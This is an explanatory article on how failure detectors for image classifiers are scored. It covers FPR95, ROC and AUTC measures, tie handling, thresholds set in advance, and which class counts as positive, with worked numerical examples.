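# Reporting failure-detection results: false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, ROC curves, risk-coverage curves and variation between seeds

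## What a failure detector does and how it is scored

Failure detection means identifying which of a machine-learning classifier's predictions are likely to be wrong. A failure detector assigns a number to every prediction, and the surrounding system keeps the predictions with high numbers and sets the others aside. This matters most where an undetected mistake can do serious harm. Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, name autonomous driving, medical diagnosis and the monitoring of nuclear power plants. When the system sets a prediction aside, it can hand over to a human, switch to a back-up with other sensors, or trigger an alarm.

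Failure detection is also called misclassification detection or failure prediction. Selective classification is closely related and uses the same rule for keeping or discarding predictions, but its score also improves when the classifier itself becomes more accurate.

### The classifier and the confidence score

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In most research on failure detection, it is a neural network that classifies images. For each image, the network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. Logits of 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "ship" become roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The class with the largest value is the prediction, here "cat". The prediction is correct if the image shows a cat, and a failure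 otherwise.

A detector gives each prediction a confidence score, and a higher score means that the prediction is more likely to be correct. The standard example is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest softmax value, which is 0.84 for the cat. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) established it as the field's baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. MSP needs no extra computation, since the classifier computes it anyway. Other detectors need more computation. For instance, Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the softmax value of the true class, because the true class is unknown at test time.

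MSP is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. It misclassified about 5% of the test images, and its MSP on those errors still averaged 80%. When a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, its MSP averaged 91%. Corbière and colleagues point out that part of the problem comes from how MSP is defined. It is the largest softmax value whether or not that value belongs to the correct class, so failures also get high scores, which overlap with those of correct predictions.

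For failure detection, though, only the order of the scores matters. A good detector scores correct predictions above failures, and squaring every MSP would change nothing if the threshold were squared too. Calibration, which is how well a score of 0.8 matches an 80% chance of being correct, is a separate property, and improving it does not necessarily improve detection. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used focal loss, a modified training objective, to train a network on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.98% to 5.66%, but all six of their failure-detection measures became very slightly worse.

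Despite its faults, MSP has proved hard to beat. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared a wide range of detectors across many datasets and found that none of the published alternatives beat simple softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still treat MSP as the standard baseline. Their own detector adds a second signal to MSP, and it matches or improves on MSP alone in 382 of 385 test settings.

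### The threshold and the four counts

The system accepts a prediction if its score is at or above a chosen threshold and rejects it otherwise. Raising the threshold rejects more failures, but when the scores of failures and correct predictions overlap, it also rejects more correct predictions.

To check how well this works, an evaluator needs test images with known classes. Comparing each prediction with the true class gives every prediction a failure label: 1 if it is wrong, 0 if it is correct. With correct predictions as the positive class, which is the convention that Jaeger and colleagues use, each prediction then falls under one of four counts:

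- True positives (TP) are correct predictions that the system accepts.
- False positives (FP) are failures that it accepts.
- True negatives (TN) are failures that it rejects.
- False negatives (FN) are correct predictions that it rejects.

A false positive is therefore a mistake that the detector accepts, and a false negative is a correct prediction that it rejects. This will seem backwards to readers who know medical testing, where "positive" usually means that something is wrong. Some papers on failure detection use the opposite convention, which affects every rate they report.

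Two rates summarise the counts:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct predictions that the system accepts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. A perfect detector would have a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%.

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 test predictions, of which 9,400 are correct and 600 are failures. One particular threshold gives these counts:

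| | Correct predictions | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 8,930 (TP) | 270 (FP) | 9,200 |
| Rejected | 470 (FN) | 330 (TN) | 800 |
| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

The TPR is 8,930 / 9,400 = 95%, and the FPR is 270 / 600 = 45%. Since the threshold accepts exactly 95% of correct predictions, the 45% is also the detector's FPR95, a common measure in this literature.

The figures above are invented but typical of published results. Zhu and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.30% and an FPR95 of 43.33% for MSP with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. Corbière and colleagues used a different network on the same images and report an FPR95 of 47.50% for MSP and 44.94% for ConfidNet. On a test set with 600 failures, the difference between those last two rates would be about 15 images.

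The table gives different rates depending on whether one divides by the column totals or the row totals. By column, the detector accepts nearly all the correct predictions and almost half of the wrong ones. By row, the error rate among accepted predictions (the selective risk) is 2.9%, compared with 6% for the classifier on its own, but the detector rejects 8% of all predictions to achieve this. A human who reviewed the 800 rejected predictions would find that most of them, 470, were correct.

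Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against scoring a detector by plain accuracy, the share of calls it gets right, because when one class is far more common than the other, always guessing the common one gives high accuracy. In the example, the detector makes the right call 8,930 + 330 = 9,260 times, or 92.6% of the time. Accepting every prediction would be right 94% of the time but would detect no failures. TPR and FPR avoid this problem by treating correct predictions and failures separately.

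### Failures and out-of-distribution inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which aims to flag inputs of a kind absent from the training data, uses the same scores and the same two rates. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied it alongside error detection, and according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper coined the term "OOD detection". The two lines of research have since developed their own benchmarks and methods, but they still use the same names for their metrics.

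What differs is the label. OOD detection sorts inputs by where they come from, and failure detection sorts predictions by whether they are right. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Show it an airplane and it has no right answer to give. This is a semantic shift, also called a new-class shift. A covariate shift changes how the inputs look and leaves the classes valid, as when photographs give way to cartoons. For such a classifier the two labels line up like this:

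| Input | Prediction | Failure? | OOD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | Cat | No | No |
| Ordinary photograph of a cat | Dog | Yes | No |
| Cartoon of a cat | Cat | No | Arguably |
| Airplane | Cat | Yes | Yes |

Only the airplane is clearly both. The misclassified photograph is the most important case in practice because, as Zhu and colleagues note, most inputs to a deployed system come from classes it was trained on, and it still gets some of them wrong.

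Jaeger and colleagues argue that the OOD label is a poor proxy for failure. The stated purpose of much OOD research is to prevent classifier errors, but its evaluations test something else. They object first that the label is subjective under covariate shift, because nobody can say exactly how unusual a picture of a cat must be to count as an outlier. Their second objection is that the OOD protocol rewards a detector for accepting in-distribution inputs even when the classifier fails on them. If all 10,000 images in the example above were in-distribution, an OOD evaluation would count them all as positives and take its negatives from another dataset. It would then credit the detector for accepting the 270 failures and penalise it for rejecting the other 330.

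A method that improves OOD detection can make failure detection worse. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, an OOD method that cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. This rate is the share of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. When Zhu and colleagues used ODIN to detect failures on CIFAR-10, the FPR95 rose from 43.33% with MSP to 59.32%, with the same network and the same accuracy. These are separate experiments, so only the directions of the two changes can be compared, not their sizes.

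Zhu and colleagues explain the reversal by working out the ideal rule for each task. If an accepted failure has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a smaller loss *c*, accepting is worthwhile when the chance of error is at most *c*, that is, when the most likely class has a true probability of at least 1 − *c*. The ideal OOD rule does not depend on the classes. It divides how common such an input is among in-distribution data by how common it is among OOD data, and accepts if the ratio is high enough. For example, if the training data for two classes form two humps along a line, the failure rule rejects inputs in the dip between them, where the class is doubtful. Far beyond either hump, the class looks obvious but there is hardly any training data, so the failure rule accepts and the OOD rule rejects. The OOD rule also rejects part of the dip, and this overlap is why MSP works tolerably for both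 tasks.

The case against the OOD label has limits, some of which Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge. Much anomaly detection involves no classifier, so it has no classification failures to label. When inputs come from new classes, every prediction on them is wrong, so the OOD label correctly marks them as failures. In Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, OOD methods did best on images from an entirely different context. The objection is strongest for ordinary mistakes and covariate shifts, where it seems right. A classifier in use will make ordinary mistakes and also receive OOD inputs, and Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose scoring the two problems together. They use one threshold to decide whether an input is in-distribution and another to decide whether to trust the predicted class, and they count both accepted OOD inputs and accepted misclassifications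 as false accepts.

### The training run and the test set

Retraining a classifier can change an input's failure label but not its OOD label. Training a neural network involves many random choices, such as the starting values of its weights, the order of the training images and the random crops and flips applied to them. The seed is a number that fixes these choices by setting the starting point of the random number generator, which then produces the same sequence every time (*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, 2022). Two runs of the same training procedure should give the same network if they share a seed and the rest of the computing environment is also the same, but runs with different seeds give different networks.

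Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, close to the example above. Of these networks, 36.2% classified test image 776 correctly and 60.7% classified image 796 correctly. Whether either image counts as a failure therefore depends largely on the seed. The scores also change with the seed, and the FPR depends on both the set of failures and the scores.

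When a detector alters the training of the classifier, it also changes which failures it is scored on. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method which makes the classifier worse can add failures that are easy to detect, and so look like the better detector. The FPR therefore needs to be reported with the classifier's accuracy.

The test set is the other source of chance. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test images into two halves and selected the quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 percentage points better than average, so their advantage was mostly luck with the images used to select them. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) separates the two sources for a related detection measure. Only more training runs reduce the variation between seeds, while a larger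 test set reduces the noise from the choice of test items. For the FPR, the relevant test-set size is the number of failures. The 10,000 predictions in the example contain only 600 failures, so each failure that crosses the threshold moves the FPR by a sixth of a percentage point.

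## The false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate

FPR95 is the share of failures that a detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of correct predictions. Lower is better. Every detector rejects the same share of correct predictions, 5%, so FPR95 compares them only on the failures they accept.

### Computing FPR95

The computation has four steps:

1. Separate the test predictions into correct predictions and failures.
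2. Sort the correct predictions by score, from highest to lowest.
3. Count down 95% of that list, rounding up. The score at that place is the threshold.
4. Count the failures that score at or above the threshold, and divide by the total number of failures.

In the earlier example, 95% of the 9,400 correct predictions is 8,930, so the threshold is the 8,930th highest score among the correct predictions. Of the 600 failures, 270 score at least that high, so the false positive rate is 45%.

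A smaller example shows how the FPR95 can depend on the score of one correct prediction. Suppose there are 20 correct predictions, and the three lowest scores are 0.41, 0.58 and 0.63. Accepting 19 of them puts the threshold at 0.58. If the five failures score 0.89, 0.72, 0.60, 0.52 and 0.37, three of them pass the threshold and the FPR95 is 60%. If the second-lowest correct prediction had scored 0.51 instead of 0.58, a fourth failure would have passed and the FPR95 would be 80%. Changing the other correct predictions' scores would not affect the FPR95, as long as one stayed below the threshold and the rest above it.

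A score unrelated to correctness gives an FPR95 of about 95%. Failures and correct predictions then have the same distribution of scores, so a threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions also accepts about 95% of failures. An FPR95 of 80% is therefore poor but still better than chance.

False positive rates above 95% also occur. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which introduced ODIN, reports such a result for its baseline, MSP. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 99.2% of images of pure random noise at the threshold that accepted 95% of real test images. Most real images scored higher than the noise images, but nearly all the noise images scored above the lowest 5% of real images.

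### Tied scores and interpolation

When all scores differ and there are thousands of them, the exact rule for choosing the threshold hardly matters. It matters a great deal when many predictions share a score. This happens when a program rounds the scores before saving them, or when the score can take only a few values. Suppose ten networks classify each image and the confidence score is the number that agree with the final prediction:

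| Networks agreeing | Correct predictions | Failures | TPR if the system accepts this score and above | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,000 | 150 | 85.1% | 25% |
| 9 | 700 | 90 | 92.6% | 40% |
| 8 | 400 | 90 | 96.8% | 55% |
| 7 or fewer | 300 | 270 | 100% | 100% |

No threshold accepts exactly 95% of the correct predictions. The 8,930th highest score is 8, so the four steps above give an FPR95 of 55%, at a true TPR of 96.8%. A program that uses the same threshold but accepts only scores above it will report 40%, at a TPR of 92.6%. Linear interpolation between the two gives 48.6%. A system could reach that rate, on average, by accepting all predictions with nine or ten votes and a random 57.5% of those with eight.

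The same detector can therefore have an FPR95 of 40%, 48.6% or 55%, a spread larger than many published improvements. In the extreme case, a detector that gives every prediction the same score gets 100% under the at-or-above rule and 95% with interpolation. Under the strict rule it gets a perfect 0%, because it accepts nothing.

The AUROC has a standard rule for ties. For example, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) counts each tie between a correct prediction and a failure as one half, which has the same effect as interpolation. FPR95 has no such rule. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) defines both of its rates with scores at or above the threshold, which is a sensible default, and interpolation is also defensible. Counting only scores strictly above the threshold is not defensible, because it lets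 the TPR fall below 95% and so makes detectors with coarse scores look better than they are. Evaluators should use the same rule for every detector in the table and, where ties are common, report the TPR actually reached next to the result.

### From image patches to failure detection

The measure is older than research on failure detection and comes from image matching. In *Learning Local Image Descriptors*, Winder and Brown (2007) wanted to tell whether two small patches, cut from different photographs, show the same point of a scene. Their software turned each patch into a list of numbers, called a descriptor, and measured the distance between the two lists. They tested it on 50,000 matching and 50,000 non-matching pairs from photographs of Notre Dame. They tuned the descriptors to maximise the area under the ROC curve, but reported the test results as the percentage of false matches at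 the point where the method detects 95% of correct matches, without saying why they chose 95%.

Their benchmark became standard for patch matching, and papers that used it kept reporting the measure. By the time of *Learning Local Image Descriptors with Deep Siamese and Triplet Convolutional Networks* (2015), the measure was called FPR95.

Some results published as false positive rates were actually false discovery rates. *Working hard to know your neighbor's margins* (Mishchuk, Mishkin and colleagues, 2017) reports that the evaluation code behind two well-known methods, MatchNet and TFeat, mistakenly computed the share of accepted pairs that were non-matching, instead of the share of non-matching pairs that were accepted. Correcting this only raised MatchNet's average from 7.74% to 8.05% and TFeat's from 6.47% to 6.64%, because the test sets held equal numbers of matching and non-matching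 pairs. In failure detection, correct predictions usually far outnumber failures, so the same bug would cause a much larger error. The detector in the earlier example would get 2.9%, which is its selective risk, instead of 45%.

The ODIN paper brought the measure to OOD detection in 2017, with in-distribution images replacing correct matches as the positives. It cites no source for the measure. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) cites the patch-matching literature, including a 2016 paper by Balntas and colleagues, who developed TFeat. It also swaps the two classes, so its FPR95 is the false alarm rate when 95% of OOD examples are detected. A year later, Corbière and colleagues reported the FPR at 95% TPR for a classifier's own mistakes, although their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve for errors. The FPR they reported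 for MSP ranged from 5.56% on handwritten digits to 67.86% on CIFAR-100, so the number depends strongly on the task.

FPR95 is still widely used. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) applies it to classifiers that recognise human actions from video, and defines it as the proportion of misclassified samples that are taken for correct ones. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues, 2026) uses it for OOD detection. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD images, a single network had an FPR95 of 80.9%, and the paper's ensemble method had 66.8%. FPR95 is also used beyond classifiers: the chain-of-thought paper applies it to wrong steps in a language model's reasoning, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) to faults in the sensors and controls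 of a simulated lunar lander. Both papers count the errors or faults as positives, so their FPR95 is again a false alarm rate.

### Why the true positive rate is high and fixed

A high TPR matters in practice because most predictions are correct, and rejecting them takes time or money. At a TPR of 95%, the system in the example sends 470 correct predictions to a human reviewer, compared with 1,880 at 80%. An operator who keeps finding nothing wrong with the rejected cases may well switch the detector off, and then it no longer matters how well the detector catches failures at that threshold.

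Fixing the TPR also makes detectors comparable. If one detector accepts 45% of failures at a TPR of 95% and another accepts 30% at a TPR of 90%, the second catches more failures but rejects twice as many correct predictions. Which is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. When two detectors have the same TPR, the one that accepts fewer failures is better, at least at that setting.

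Third, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that performance at one strict threshold allows clear comparisons among strong detectors, whereas the AUROC averages over all thresholds and bunches up near 100%. ODIN's best-known result illustrates this. The method divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and changes each image very slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to raise the scores of in-distribution images more than those of other images. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against crops from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, ODIN cut the FPR from 34.7% to 4.3%, as mentioned earlier, and raised the AUROC from 95.3% to 99.1%. The change in the FPR looks much larger, although both measures describe the same two sets of scores.

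Part of this contrast is only a matter of presentation. The gap between the AUROC and 100% shrank from 4.7 to 0.9 points, a factor of about five, while the FPR shrank by a factor of eight. Reporting 100% minus the AUROC would therefore show most of the improvement. A larger difference in percentage points is also not more trustworthy in itself, since FPR95 usually has a larger sampling error.

The headline result also came from one of ODIN's most favourable tests. With a Wide ResNet instead, on the same pair of datasets, the FPR fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. ODIN's two settings were also tuned separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 held-out images from it, to give the lowest FPR at 95% TPR. This gave ODIN an advantage on this measure over the baseline, which was not tuned. In the paper's experiments, however, the choice of OOD images for tuning seemed to make little difference.

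For ordinary failures, AUROC scores are less compressed near 100% because detectors are further from perfect. When ConfidNet lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 by 2.6 points, the AUROC rose from 91.53% to 92.12%. The first two reasons for using FPR95 therefore matter more here than the third.

### Whether 95% is the right value

These reasons support a high TPR, but 90% or 98% would satisfy them as well as 95% does. Hendrycks and colleagues use 95% for images and 90% for text. Tsiligkaridis (2020), in *Failure Prediction by Confidence Estimation of Uncertainty-Aware Dirichlet Networks*, uses 85% for failure detection and does not explain the choice. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, use 80% because they consider rejecting 20% of correct predictions a reasonable false alarm rate. Even at that lenient setting, they found that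 detectors missed a very high share of errors on most of their six medical datasets.

The choice of TPR affects the FPR so much that results at different TPRs cannot be compared. On CIFAR-10, Tsiligkaridis reports an FPR of 24.61% for MSP, about half the 47.50% that Corbière and colleagues report. The networks differ, but that does not explain the gap, since Tsiligkaridis's MSP baseline has the lower AUROC, 89.22% against 91.53%. Its FPR is lower mainly because it is measured at a TPR that allows three times as many correct predictions to be rejected.

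In a real application, the right TPR depends on how harmful an accepted failure is compared with a rejection. Suppose the detector in the example had an FPR of 25% at a TPR of 85%. Lowering the TPR from 95% to 85% would catch 120 more failures and reject 940 more correct predictions, or 1,060 more rejections in total. That is worthwhile if accepting a failure is more than 1,060 / 120, or about nine, times as bad as a rejection. Missing a tumour is surely worse than nine extra looks by a radiologist, but mislabelling a holiday photograph is not worse than checking nine by hand. The best operating point also depends on the task in patch matching. According to *Revisiting Binary Local Image Description for Resource Limited Devices* (2021), FPR95 suits the benchmark task of verifying pairs of patches but is far from the best operating point for matching whole images, where wrong pairs are very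 numerous and false matches are harmful.

A true positive rate below 95% is more suitable for small test sets. One of Bernhardt and colleagues' datasets has 780 breast ultrasound images, with a fifth used for testing. Their baseline classifier gets 74% of the test images right, or about 115. The threshold for a 95% true positive rate depends on the six correct predictions with the lowest confidence scores, compared with 23 for an 80% rate.

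The reason to use a 95% TPR is that most other papers do. That is a good enough reason when comparing results with published ones, but not when making a decision about a particular system. For such a decision, an evaluator who knows roughly how serious each kind of mistake is should also report the FPR at the TPR that best balances them.

### Thresholds set on the test data

The main objection to FPR95 is that no deployed system can set its threshold this way. Researchers pick the threshold from the test scores once they know which predictions were correct, but a deployed system needs one before the first input arrives. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) adds that OOD benchmarks treat each OOD dataset as a separate problem, so the threshold may change from one dataset to the next. A deployed system would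 have a single threshold, and nobody would know which kind of unfamiliar input was coming.

How serious this is depends on which scores set the threshold:

| Measure | Scores that set the threshold | What changes the threshold, for a given classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 for failures | Correct predictions | A new set of correct predictions |
| FPR at 95% TPR for OOD inputs, as for ODIN | In-distribution inputs | A new in-distribution test set |
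| False alarm rate at 95% detection | Failures or OOD inputs | Every new set of failures or OOD inputs |
| Error rate where both kinds of error are equal | Both groups | A change in either group |

The objection is strongest for the last two rows, because setting a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires already having those inputs. In the first two rows, the threshold does not depend on the failures or OOD inputs. An engineer can collect ordinary labelled data before deployment, find the score that accepts 95% of the correct predictions, and keep that score as the threshold.

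Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how much the choice matters for two detectors on CIFAR-10: ODIN and SNGP, a network designed to be less confident about inputs far from its training data. They compared three thresholds. The first makes the two error rates equal on each OOD dataset separately. The second accepts 95% of in-distribution images. The third makes the two error rates equal on CIFAR-100, which served as a validation set of OOD images, and then stays the same for the other datasets. These are the results for TinyImageNet and for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs:

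| Detector and threshold | In-distribution images rejected | TinyImageNet images accepted | SVHN images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, separate for each dataset | 4.7% / 18.5% | 4.7% | 18.5% |
| ODIN, 95% of in-distribution accepted | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| ODIN, set on CIFAR-100 | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| SNGP, separate for each dataset | 8.4% / 5.0% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| SNGP, 95% of in-distribution accepted | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.0% |
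| SNGP, set on CIFAR-100 | 16.2% | 3.2% | 0.8% |

With a separate threshold for each dataset, ODIN seems to handle SVHN tolerably, misclassifying 18.5% of the SVHN images and 18.5% of the in-distribution images. With one threshold for all datasets, it must either accept 50.9% of the SVHN images or reject a fifth of the in-distribution ones, a choice that the separate thresholds hid. The FPR at 95% TPR is that same 50.9% when in-distribution images are the positives. This form of the measure therefore already exposes the problem, and the criticism applies to measures that adapt the threshold to the OOD data.

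For failure detection, the objection matters most when the test data change. Suppose an evaluator tests a classifier on sharp photographs and then on blurred ones. Blur usually causes more failures and lowers the scores of correct predictions. The FPR95 for the blurred photographs is then computed at a new, lower threshold, which again rejects 5% of the correct predictions. A deployed system would keep the threshold from the sharp photographs and might reject 20% or 30% of the correct predictions on blurred ones, which the two FPR95 values would not show.

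Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend using the same threshold for all OOD datasets in an evaluation, and setting it either on in-distribution data or on a validation set of OOD inputs that is not used in the final test. This is good advice for failure detection too, with correct predictions on held-out data taking the place of in-distribution inputs. The first option makes fewer assumptions, because a threshold set on OOD inputs such as CIFAR-100 works only to the extent that later OOD inputs resemble them.

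### The area under the threshold curve

The same paper proposes a new measure, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), because AUROC and FPR95 don't measure how wide the gap is between the two groups of scores. Two detectors can both have an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 0% on the test set, even if one leaves a wide gap and the other almost none. With a narrow gap, a slightly misplaced threshold would cause many errors.

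AUTC works with an OOD score between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely to be OOD. At every threshold from 0 to 1, it takes the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector rejects and the share of OOD inputs that it accepts. Plotting each share against the threshold gives two curves, and AUTC is the average of the areas under them:

AUTC = (area under the rejected in-distribution share + area under the accepted OOD share) / 2

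A lower AUTC is better. A perfect detector that scores every in-distribution input 0 and every OOD input 1 has an AUTC of 0%, and an uninformative detector has an AUTC of 50%. In the paper's simulations, two detectors with a perfect AUROC had AUTCs of 5.2% and 42.7%.

The formula has a simpler form. An in-distribution input with an OOD score of 0.3 is on the wrong side of every threshold below 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the first area. An OOD input with a score of 0.9 is on the wrong side of every threshold above 0.9 and contributes 0.1 to the second. Averaging over all inputs gives:

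AUTC = (1 − (mean score of OOD inputs − mean score of in-distribution inputs)) / 2

AUTC is thus the distance between two averages, reversed so that lower is better. It therefore changes when the scores are transformed, which is its main limitation, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose every in-distribution input scores 0.5 and every OOD input 0.6. The AUTC is 0.45, close to uninformative. Rescaling the scores so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1 lowers the AUTC to 0, even though the order of the inputs, which is all that matters for detection, stays the same. The gap between the scores is wider, but any new input that would have fallen in the old gap also falls in the new one.

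In the experiment with real detectors, SNGP has the better AUTC on TinyImageNet, 26.4% against 33.6% for ODIN. Yet at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images, SNGP accepts 14.1% of the TinyImageNet images and ODIN only 4.3%. SNGP's false positive rate also changes more when the threshold moves to the one set on CIFAR-100, by 11 points against 4 for ODIN. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that, for each detector, the rate moved most on the dataset with the highest AUTC. This pattern does not hold between detectors, which are what a benchmark is meant to compare.

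They also note that AUTC rewards scores near 0 and 1 even where accurate probabilities would lie in between, and that it gives both kinds of error equal weight. Because AUTC covers all thresholds, they recommend reporting it with the error rates at one fixed threshold. Those error rates seem more useful than AUTC itself. AUTC may help someone choose a threshold for one detector on a fixed scale, but it is a poor basis for ranking detectors whose scores come from different formulas.

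### Reporting a threshold set in advance

An evaluator who sets the threshold in advance needs labelled data that neither the classifier nor the detector has trained on, because networks fit their training data too well. In Corbière and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, accuracy was 95.56% on the training images and 65.96% on held-out ones. Scores on training images also tend to be too high, so a threshold based on them would reject far more than 5% of correct predictions on new images.

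Suppose the validation set has 4,700 correct predictions. Setting the threshold at the 4,465th highest of their scores accepts 95% of them. The evaluator then applies this threshold unchanged to the 10,000 test predictions from the example, where it will rarely accept exactly 95% of the correct ones. If it accepts 8,836 of the 9,400 correct predictions and 252 of the 600 failures, the evaluator should report a TPR of 94.0% and an FPR of 42.0%, at a threshold set for 95% TPR on validation data.

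Both rates are necessary. Compared with the threshold that gives an FPR of 42%, the threshold from the test set catches 18 more failures and rejects 94 more correct predictions, so the same detector's FPR is 45%. Without the TPR, the 42% would look like an improvement. For the same reason, the 42% should not go into a column headed FPR95 next to results at exactly 95% TPR. The ordinary FPR95 is better for comparing detectors because they all have the same TPR, while the pair of rates shows what a user would get.

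Some recent work evaluates a detector's scores separately from its decisions at a fixed threshold. Mittag and colleagues report the false alarm rate at 95% detection to measure how well the scores separate faulty from normal operation. To measure the delay before an alarm, they use thresholds set beforehand on fault-free runs, usually at a high percentile of the scores. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), on detecting failures in robot tasks, first evaluates the scores without a threshold. It then evaluates the yes-or-no decisions with thresholds from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to keep a chosen error rate under a limit. That limit holds only if new data resemble the held-out data. On a test set from another source, such as a second hospital, the TPR may be far from its target, and the size of the gap is worth reporting.

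## Which class counts as positive

The meaning of "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" depends on which class counts as positive. If correct predictions are the positives, it is the share of failures that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of correct predictions, which is FPR95 as defined above. If failures are the positives, it is the share of correct predictions that the detector rejects when it rejects 95% of failures. Many papers also call this second quantity FPR95, but "false alarm rate at 95% detection" is a clearer name.

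OOD detection has the same ambiguity, with in-distribution inputs in place of correct predictions and OOD inputs in place of failures. Readers cannot tell from the number alone which measure a paper reports, because lower is better for both, a perfect detector gets 0% on both, and a score unrelated to correctness gets about 95% on both.

### How the two measures are related

Making failures the positive class changes both rates at every threshold:

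New TPR = rejected failures / all failures = 1 − FPR

New FPR = rejected correct predictions / all correct predictions = 1 − TPR

An operating point (FPR, TPR) becomes (1 − TPR, 1 − FPR). In the running example, (45%, 95%) becomes (5%, 55%). That threshold catches only 55% of failures, so catching 95% requires a higher threshold. Suppose a higher threshold accepts 70% of correct predictions and 5% of failures. The point (5%, 70%) then becomes (30%, 95%), so the false alarm rate at 95% detection is 30%.

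| | Threshold for FPR95 | Threshold for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 8,930 (95%) | 6,580 (70%) |
| Correct predictions rejected | 470 (5%) | 2,820 (30%) |
| Failures accepted | 270 (45%) | 30 (5%) |
| Failures rejected | 330 (55%) | 570 (95%) |

The same detector can therefore have a published "FPR95" of 45% or 30%. The 45% is useful to an operator who can lose only 5% of correct predictions, and the 30% to one who must catch nearly all failures, which would mean setting aside 3,390 of the 10,000 predictions.

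The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR over all thresholds. FPR95 is measured near the top of the curve, where the TPR is 95%, and the false alarm rate near the left edge, where the FPR is 5%. Reversing the classes reflects the curve across the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The area under the curve stays the same, so a matching AUROC does not show that two papers use the same convention.

A reader also cannot convert one measure into the other. With an FPR95 of 45%, the false alarm rate could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, and narrowing that range requires the scores or the full curve.

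FPR95 rises most when correct predictions get very low scores, whereas the false alarm rate rises most when failures get very high ones.

Suppose, for example, that the scores of correct predictions are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of failures with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The FPR95 is then 25%, but the false alarm rate is 61% because some failures score very high. Swapping the two standard deviations swaps these two rates and leaves the AUROC at 91%. If the standard deviations were equal, the two rates would be equal.

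Wrong labels in the test set are also a bigger problem for the false alarm rate than for the FPR95. Suppose the 30 highest-scoring failures in the running example were really correct predictions on mislabelled images. Correcting the labels would lower the FPR95 only from 45% to about 42%. The false alarm rate could fall much further, because the threshold would no longer have to reject all 570 genuine failures to reach 95% detection and could accept 28 of them.

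### Detectors that change places

Reversing the classes can change which detector looks best. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated the scores of nine imaginary OOD detectors, three of which have the same AUROC of 84.68%. Their paper counts OOD inputs as positive, so its "FPR95" is the false alarm rate at 95% detection, and FPR95 in the sense used above appears there as "FNR95". These are the results for the three detectors, with the numbers they have in the paper:

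| Detector | OOD inputs accepted when 95% of in-distribution inputs are accepted | In-distribution inputs rejected when 95% of OOD inputs are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 46.46% | 60.80% |
| 8 | 80.14% | 46.34% |
| 9 | 53.70% | 62.61% |

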